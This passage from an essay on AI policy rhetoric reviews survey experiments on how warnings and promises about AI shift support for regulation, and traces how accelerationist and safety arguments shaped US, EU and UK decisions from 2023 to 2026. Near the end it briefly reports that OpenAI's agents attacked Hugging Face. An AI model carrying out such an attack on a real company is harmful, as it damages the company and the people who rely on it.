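The 4.2-point fall is weak evidence. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted its direction, so they used a one-sided test, and even with this more lenient test the chance of a fall that large by luck was about 7%. An ordinary two-sided test would double that. Support for regulation moved only about a fifth as far as beliefs did, and it remained strong among people who had just read good news. It made little difference whether the news came from a scientist or a journalist.

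Warnings of extinction have been studied less. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested one in an experiment with a nationally representative American sample. Some people read a sentence saying that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message and 59% of those who read that it could improve lives. Because the sentence combines everyday harm with extinction, the experiment can't separate their effects. It also predates ChatGPT.

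A longer warning may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

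These people chose to attend, and there was no comparison group. After an evening on the book, they may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The event could hardly have changed their views on policy, because 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Field's small experiment, which did assign warnings at random, found no clear effect on AI researchers.

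### Why the effects differ

Some of the difference comes from the comparison group. Rodrik and Di Tella, in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, found that support for government action rose sharply when people read about layoffs, whether the cause was technology, bad management or competition from abroad. Ladreit found almost no change, but her comparison group had read about layoffs too. Together, the results suggest that people want governments to help when workers lose their jobs, and that it matters little whether technology was the cause.

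People also judge job losses by whether they seem fair, and those caused by automation often do. Among Ladreit's respondents who read about layoffs with no stated cause, 35.7% thought firms were justified in replacing people with robots to get better work at lower cost. The share was 4.2 points higher among those who read that machines were the cause. In the experiment by Magistro and colleagues, the price of the product mattered most. When the price fell by half, people rated the fairness of the firm's decision at 3.52, compared with 3.19 when the price didn't change. Most Americans doubt that everyone will share in AI's gains, so an accelerationist might persuade more people by pointing to a cheaper medicine than by forecasting economic growth.

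Readers of the vague account thought the layoffs were fairer but wanted just as much retraining. Their position was roughly Atkinson's, that the layoffs should go ahead and the government should look after the workers.

Ladreit's other explanation is that people think their own jobs are safe. The article about machines made her respondents more worried about American workers in general, but not about themselves. Golin and Rauh told workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation. This made the workers more likely to say they would join a union, but not more likely to plan on retraining. The effect came mostly from those who had underestimated their risk. Battiston and colleagues also cite an unpublished experiment in which workers watched videos of AI doing the main task of their own occupation. This affected their support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for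 ordinary redistribution.

Fear for one's own job can't fully explain why framing changes support for intervention, however. The speeches that Battiston and colleagues wrote changed how many people wanted politicians to intervene, but not how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, expected people to favour regulation more strongly after news about threats to their own type of work. They found only modest effects on average, but strong ones among people who knew more about technology, who may find it easier to see how a story about software applies to them.

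Warnings generally moved people more than promises did. The pessimistic speech changed support for intervention more than twice as much as the optimistic one did, and the article about harm changed support for developing AI nearly three times as much as the article about benefits did. A lack of room to become more hopeful doesn't explain the difference, because 64% of people in the speech experiment already wanted intervention, so support had further to fall than to rise. Kuo and Gallego's result fits the same pattern, because an argument that regulation will make a country poorer is a warning.

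Most of these messages were also one-sided, which probably made their effects larger. The two experiments that combined arguments got opposite results. The balanced speech raised support for intervention, while the combined text in Kuo and Gallego's European survey lowered support for regulation. In each case the more worrying argument had more influence, and it was about jobs in the speech and the cost of rules in the survey.

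Effects can also fade. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, and those who had read different speeches no longer differed detectably in the policies they wanted. With roughly 750 people in each group, the survey would almost certainly have detected the original nine-point gap between the optimistic and pessimistic speeches if it had lasted, but it could have missed the smaller effect of the optimistic speech. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government in the meantime may also have made participants forget the fictional politician's speech.

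Arntz and colleagues, by contrast, found in a follow-up survey that people remained less worried. They had given people a fact that most found trustworthy and new, and its effect may last longer than that of a speech.

### Regulation, compensation and slowing down

Only the optimists in the study by Arntz and colleagues became noticeably less willing to compensate workers after any of these messages. Compensation was already popular. Close to 75% of Ladreit's respondents who read about layoffs with no stated cause supported retraining and financial assistance, and retraining was the favourite policy in all three of the groups that Magistro and colleagues compared. In the speech experiment, support for redistribution rose slightly after every speech, including the optimistic one.

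Support for regulation changes more, and it depends on what people hear about the rule as well as about AI. Good news about AI lowered support a little or not at all, but telling people directly what a rule might cost lowered it in all five European countries. Opponents of release approval would therefore probably do better to emphasize what approval might cost than to praise creative destruction.

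The experiments provide the least evidence about support for slowing AI down. In the May 2024 experiment, people who read about AI's harms agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points out of 7, that scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI applications. Taken literally, this requirement would stop nearly every release. The article about benefits had no effect on this view. One of Kuo and Gallego's policies would make it harder for firms to adopt technology that cuts jobs or wages, but it would slow the use of existing machines rather than the development of more dangerous ones.

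None of these researchers tested the claim that nobody can stop AI. That claim might affect support for a pause more than support for any other measure, because a person could think a pause is desirable and still oppose it as futile. Even the optimistic politician, who promises not to stop the march of technology, assumes that governments could stop it.

They didn't test the argument about a race with China either. Kuo and Gallego came closest when they mentioned competition with other countries, but they named no rival and applied the point only to two policies on workplace technology. A survey experiment in seven countries, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives some reason to doubt that people would abandon safety rules as soon as someone mentioned a rival. It randomly varied the features of possible AI rules. On average, people preferred safety to innovation and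 international regulation to national regulation. The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, where rivalry between countries is most obvious, though participants did not first read a speech about losing the race.

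## The rhetoric in AI policy, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can test how a speech affects voters by giving it to one group and not another, but they can't run that experiment on governors or presidents. To find out whether talk of creative destruction has changed AI policy, we have to look at what officials wrote, who advised them and the order of events.

The case that an argument influenced a policy decision is fairly strong if an official text repeats the argument and the decision came after someone who already held that view took office. Even then, the decision may have had another cause, such as competition with China, lobbying and campaign donations, or the dislike of regulation that many politicians felt long before ChatGPT.

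The text also has to contain the by-product claim or the cleansing claim. Anyone who makes either claim admits that AI will do damage. Officials often say that a rule would harm innovation, but that isn't enough, because they may just think the rule would do no good.

### What technology leaders were writing

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examines how the people who fund and build AI write about it. Pérez-Urbina identified 19 of them, mostly chief executives and venture capitalists, and analysed two texts by each of the seven who had written most about AI. He labelled sentences that showed excessive trust in technology, such as claims that it is always the answer, and sentences that admitted risks or contradicted that trust. He counted the labels per 1,000 words, gave some kinds double weight, and subtracted the total for critical sentences from the total for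 trusting ones.

| Author | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai, Google | −6.4 (2020) | 28.8 (2025) |
| Vinod Khosla, Khosla Ventures | −0.9 (2017) | 32.4 (2024) |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 9.5 (2024) | 55.2 (2024) |

Scores rose for five of the seven authors. That is weak evidence of a trend, because if each score were as likely to fall as to rise, five or more would rise about 23% of the time. Altman's two texts came out in the same year, so he may only have been writing for different readers. Pichai's later text came out after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, so politicians may have influenced the executives as much as the other way round. Pérez-Urbina doesn't claim to have measured any effect on policy.

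Pérez-Urbina found that in 13 of the 14 texts, the writer admitted some risk and then justified it, played it down or proposed a technical fix. He found no admission of risk in the exception, Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. So these leaders usually make the by-product claim, or something close to it, when they write about AI.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared Andreessen's manifesto with texts by two research organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that AI could kill everyone and wants governments to be able to shut down its development. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) defends people's right to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such texts narrow the options governments consider. They chose one text from each side and didn't trace any of them into a law, so their argument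 is about what manifestos could do.

### The veto of SB 1047

Under California's SB 1047, developers of models that cost at least 100 million dollars to train would have had to disclose when they would shut those models down. This requirement resembles MIRI's demands.

According to Local News Matters (2024), more than 130 startup founders and the startup incubator Y Combinator signed a letter warning that vague language in California's AI regulation bill could "kill California tech". Pluribus News reported that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz predicted "a huge butterfly effect" on innovation. Hardly any startup spends 100 million dollars on training a model. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that the bill was aimed at the largest companies, and that all of them either lobbied against it or belonged to a trade group that did.

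Some smaller developers had a better reason to worry. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought that a developer who had done the proper safety tests could still be liable if someone else modified its model and caused harm. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes him and describes a letter from eight Democratic members of Congress, who argued that the bill would put California's economy at risk "with very little public safety benefit". They were making an ordinary objection to a rule they thought was bad, and didn't argue that anyone should accept a catastrophe for the sake of growth.

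Governor Gavin Newsom gave similar reasons for his veto. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that rules based on a model's size and cost would miss small models that might be just as dangerous. He used the word "disruptions" once, in a list of AI's risks, and "race" once, about the race to regulate. He didn't mention creative destruction. He worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but also wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

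Andreessen publicly thanked Newsom for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", but Newsom's letter contains nothing like this.

Lobbying is a better explanation. Teri Olle, a sponsor of the bill, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Newsom noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, a reason for any governor to be careful. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, accuses Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator of making false claims about the bill, including that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse.

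Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom chose the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had written that the bill would harm American innovation, to lead a group proposing new guardrails. Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in her startup. But exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on the group's work and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law suggests that Li did not bring accelerationism to state policy.

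The campaign may have had more effect on the terms of the debate. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the fight "opened the floodgates" for setting regulation against innovation. In Kuo and Gallego's experiment, people who read about a rule's cost supported it less, which suggests why that argument would be useful.

### The repeal of Biden's order

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".

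Trump promised to cancel Biden's order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, seven months before Andreessen endorsed him in July 2024. Andreessen is an obvious person to suspect of influencing that decision, because he published his manifesto two weeks before the order and gave money to the Trump campaign's allies as well as endorsing him. Trump also promised to stop people using AI to censor Americans, and the Republican platform of 2024 complained that Biden's order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

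Conservative media were making similar complaints. Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, found that Fox News mainly presents AI risk as a Chinese threat, as overreach by the left, and as an individual responsibility. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that right-leaning outlets warned that the government might misuse AI to "push a leftist agenda". A viewer who believed this could support repeal and still fear AI. Neither study shows that television changed Trump's mind, but his promises include the complaint about censorship, and the timing fits that complaint as an influence on him better than it fits Andreessen.

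### Vance in Paris and Washington

Vice President JD Vance is more likely to have carried the argument into office. Axios (2025) describes him as a former venture capitalist who has helped bring Silicon Valley closer to Washington, and Andreessen had invested in his fund.

In February 2025, Vance told an international summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He argued that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). Critics of the industry share this Schumpeterian worry. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) warns that licensing and costly compliance rules could favour the leading companies over small developers. SB 1047 would have avoided this problem because it applied only to the largest developers.

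The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech as a vision of "permissionless innovation", the title of an earlier book by Adam Thierer, an analyst at the institute. But Vance said AI would never replace human beings, so he didn't ask his audience to accept any losses.

A month later, at a summit that Andreessen Horowitz organised in Washington, Vance conceded that innovation does "sometimes cause labor market disruptions" but said that Americans have tended to become more productive and better paid (Vance 2025, *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*). This is the by-product claim, and his main example is the cash machine. He says banks now employ more people in customer service than when the machines arrived. That is a good answer to the fears of the 1970s, but the number of American bank tellers has fallen by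 more than a third since 2010, as people have moved to banking on their phones.

Vance also told the audience he had been "very moved by Marc's manifesto from a few years ago about America". He probably meant Andreessen's 2020 essay *It's Time to Build*, since he then spoke of a nation of builders.

In the same speech, Vance strongly objected to treating lost jobs as acceptable. He described a Silicon Valley dinner where he had said that people who lost their jobs would lose the dignity and purpose of their work, even if something replaced their wages. When a chief executive replied that immersive video games would provide the purpose, Vance's wife texted him under the table that they had to leave.

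The record therefore contains the text and the person, but Vance gave the speech two months after Trump revoked Biden's order. He also gave another reason for moving quickly, saying that China now makes more commercial ships than the rest of the world combined and asking whether such a country would pass up the chance to use AI against its rivals. The speech looks more like a justification for a policy the administration had already chosen than a cause of it.

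### The race in the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The first three sentences of the introduction use the word "race" three times and describe a contest for "global dominance". The introduction doesn't use the words "disruption" or "creative destruction". It promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at the same time, and says AI should complement workers rather than replace them.

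The plan later proposes rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, which shows that some losses were expected. It also calls for a "try-first" culture in industries that are slow to adopt AI, such as health care, which sounds like startup advice. Two White House advisers came from venture capital. David Sacks advised the president on AI, and Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

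But the plan also supports research on how to understand and control AI systems, and it gives a government centre the job of testing leading models for national security risks. The government, which now employed Andreessen's former partner, was thus funding some "risk management", a term Andreessen had listed among the names of the campaign he opposed.

### The fight over state laws

Andreessen's allies wanted Washington to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

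Opposition to the ban was less solid than the vote suggests. Until the night before, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, had been negotiating a shorter ban with its main supporter, Ted Cruz. When she withdrew from the talks, the ban could no longer pass, and senators who might have voted for a compromise voted with the majority. Still, 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban, and they were not hostile to business. If accelerationists had persuaded most of the Republican Party, more than one senator would probably have voted to keep it.

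In August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some of them. His stated reason was that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy".

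People who like creative destruction probably influenced that order, since they had jobs in the White House, money and a clear demand. But the order doesn't include their argument. A race with China is a better reason to give a Republican governor, who may care about his own workers and not want them disrupted.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) came closer to the cleansing claim. Musk has long told his engineers to delete parts and steps from a process. If they don't put back at least a tenth of them, he says, they haven't deleted enough. In February 2025 the Energy Department dismissed as many as 350 people from the agency that looks after nuclear weapons, and took most of them back within days. That month Musk told Trump's cabinet that DOGE would make mistakes but fix them quickly.

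The method suits cases where mistakes are easy to undo, but people who have found another job may not come back. About 300,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025, according to Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office and a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz.

The cuts nearly reached the government's AI safety staff. Officials targeted recent hires, who have less job protection, and the US AI Safety Institute was little more than a year old. In February its parent agency expected to lose about 500 people, many of them from the institute and from the office that subsidises chip factories. The chip office was central to the race with China, so the planned cuts seem to have been indiscriminate rather than an attack on AI safety. The agency dismissed far fewer people at first, and the institute survived.

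Other changes to the institute were deliberate. Wired reported in March that new instructions to the institute's research partners dropped the term "AI safety" and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". In June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Hansen found the same complaint on Fox News.

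Musk, the official most eager to dismantle the bureaucracy, had also wanted a new AI regulator. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047, saying that California should probably pass it. People can be willing to break institutions and still worry about losing control of AI.

### The turn in 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

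Proposals in Congress go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three, none of them yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, whereas the House voted in May 2025 to override them.

| Proposal | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards, though the regulator could still block dangerous models |
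| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Public opinion can't fully explain the turn, because large majorities already wanted more regulation in 2025, when the administration was moving in the other direction. Ignoring those majorities had become politically riskier by the time of the accord, which came five weeks before midterm elections in which AI data centres had become a prominent issue.

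AI systems had also given officials something concrete to worry about. According to the Civitas Institute, the British government's AI Security Institute found in tests that an unskilled attacker could use Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to carry out extensive cyberattacks. Both companies held the models back from general release. Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Officials who thought warnings about AI were science fiction could dismiss a manifesto, but they would find it harder to dismiss a government test and an attack on a real company.

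We can't tell how much each of these mattered, because they all happened within a few months. The companies also had their own reasons to sign, since voluntary promises can prevent stricter laws.

Accelerationists were not necessarily the reason the accord stayed voluntary. Biden, who is not considered an accelerationist, also began with voluntary commitments, from seven companies in July 2023.

Some defenders of the economic argument have not changed their position. Basharzad, replying to the economists' letter "We Must Act Now", argues that governments should "do nothing about AI" until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm, because early rules could protect existing firms from competition. That is reasonable for jobs, where the evidence so far is mixed, but it doesn't address cyberattacks, which governments can respond to without waiting for employment figures.

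### Europe, where the argument is in the text

The idea of creative destruction has influenced policy more clearly in the European Union. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's economy requested by the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. He complained that Europe had too few new companies "rising up to disrupt existing industries". A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's coming rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in health care. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules by up to 16 months.

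Here the text, the person and the timing all fit, but lobbying is a strong rival explanation, since dozens of large European companies had also asked for a delay. The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, and Vance's speech had also put pressure on Europe.

Draghi wanted more new companies, with help for workers who lost their jobs, so his argument is close to Aghion's. His argument didn't stop the EU's rules on the most powerful models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026).

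### The charge that fear distorts policy

Many defenders of fast AI development think this inquiry looks at the wrong rhetoric. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), published by the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, argues that extreme warnings about extinction push politicians towards rules that could stop useful innovation. It uses "technopanic" to mean an intense public reaction to a new technology. It says that newspapers reward frightening predictions, that AI companies advertise the power of their products by calling them dangerous, and that a few donors have paid for much of the campaign warning of extinction.

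In April 2023 the British investor Ian Hogarth published a column in the Financial Times called "We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI". He proposed that governments confine the most advanced research to a secure "island" and make it illegal elsewhere. Two months later, the British government appointed him to lead its AI taskforce. The text, the person and the timing fit together well, and better than in any of the American cases.

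But despite Hogarth's worry, his taskforce didn't make advanced AI research illegal. It became a testing institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That month Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The institute later tested Mythos and GPT-5.5.

The rest of the evidence in *The AI Technopanic* is weaker. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite the rise in AI bills from more than 90 in mid-2023 to nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress by April 2024. But millions of people had started using ChatGPT in the meantime, and many of the bills dealt with problems such as fake videos. They also cite a report for the State Department that compared advanced AI to weapons of mass destruction. By their own account, the department commissioned it in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the panic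 of 2023 can't have been the reason. They concede that most governments had not acted on the more extreme proposals.

Later versions of the charge have the same problem. An article in The Fulcrum argues that emotion is driving state bills that ban AI therapy tools or limit companion chatbots. But parents had already sued over the deaths of children who used such chatbots, so legislators were reacting to particular cases as well as to fear. City Journal blames fear for New York governor Kathy Hochul's reversal on driverless cars. It says these cars can be up to 96% less likely than human drivers to have crashes that injure people. If so, the reversal may lead to more deaths. But it also notes that a drivers' group supported by Uber welcomed the reversal, and drivers have an obvious reason to oppose driverless taxis whether or not anyone is afraid of them.

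The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that donors worried about AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions, and that this spending produced a supply of people for AI companies, think tanks and the federal government. Campaigners have since turned to the public. One group, ControlAI, sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a 2026 letter, the AI researcher Andrew Ng objects to organisations that survey people to find messages that will turn them against AI. Political campaigns of every kind test their messages this way, so the practice shows what the organisations want, but not whether they succeed.

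That money and those people didn't prevent the repeal of Biden's order, the renaming of the AI Safety Institute or the order against state laws. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that the extreme warnings may have contributed. Lawfare quotes him complaining that "some of the least sensible voices" came to dominate the earlier debate, with language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. If he is right, frightening talk made it easier for the administration to drop safety rules in 2025, the reverse of what Weiss-Blatt and colleagues expected.
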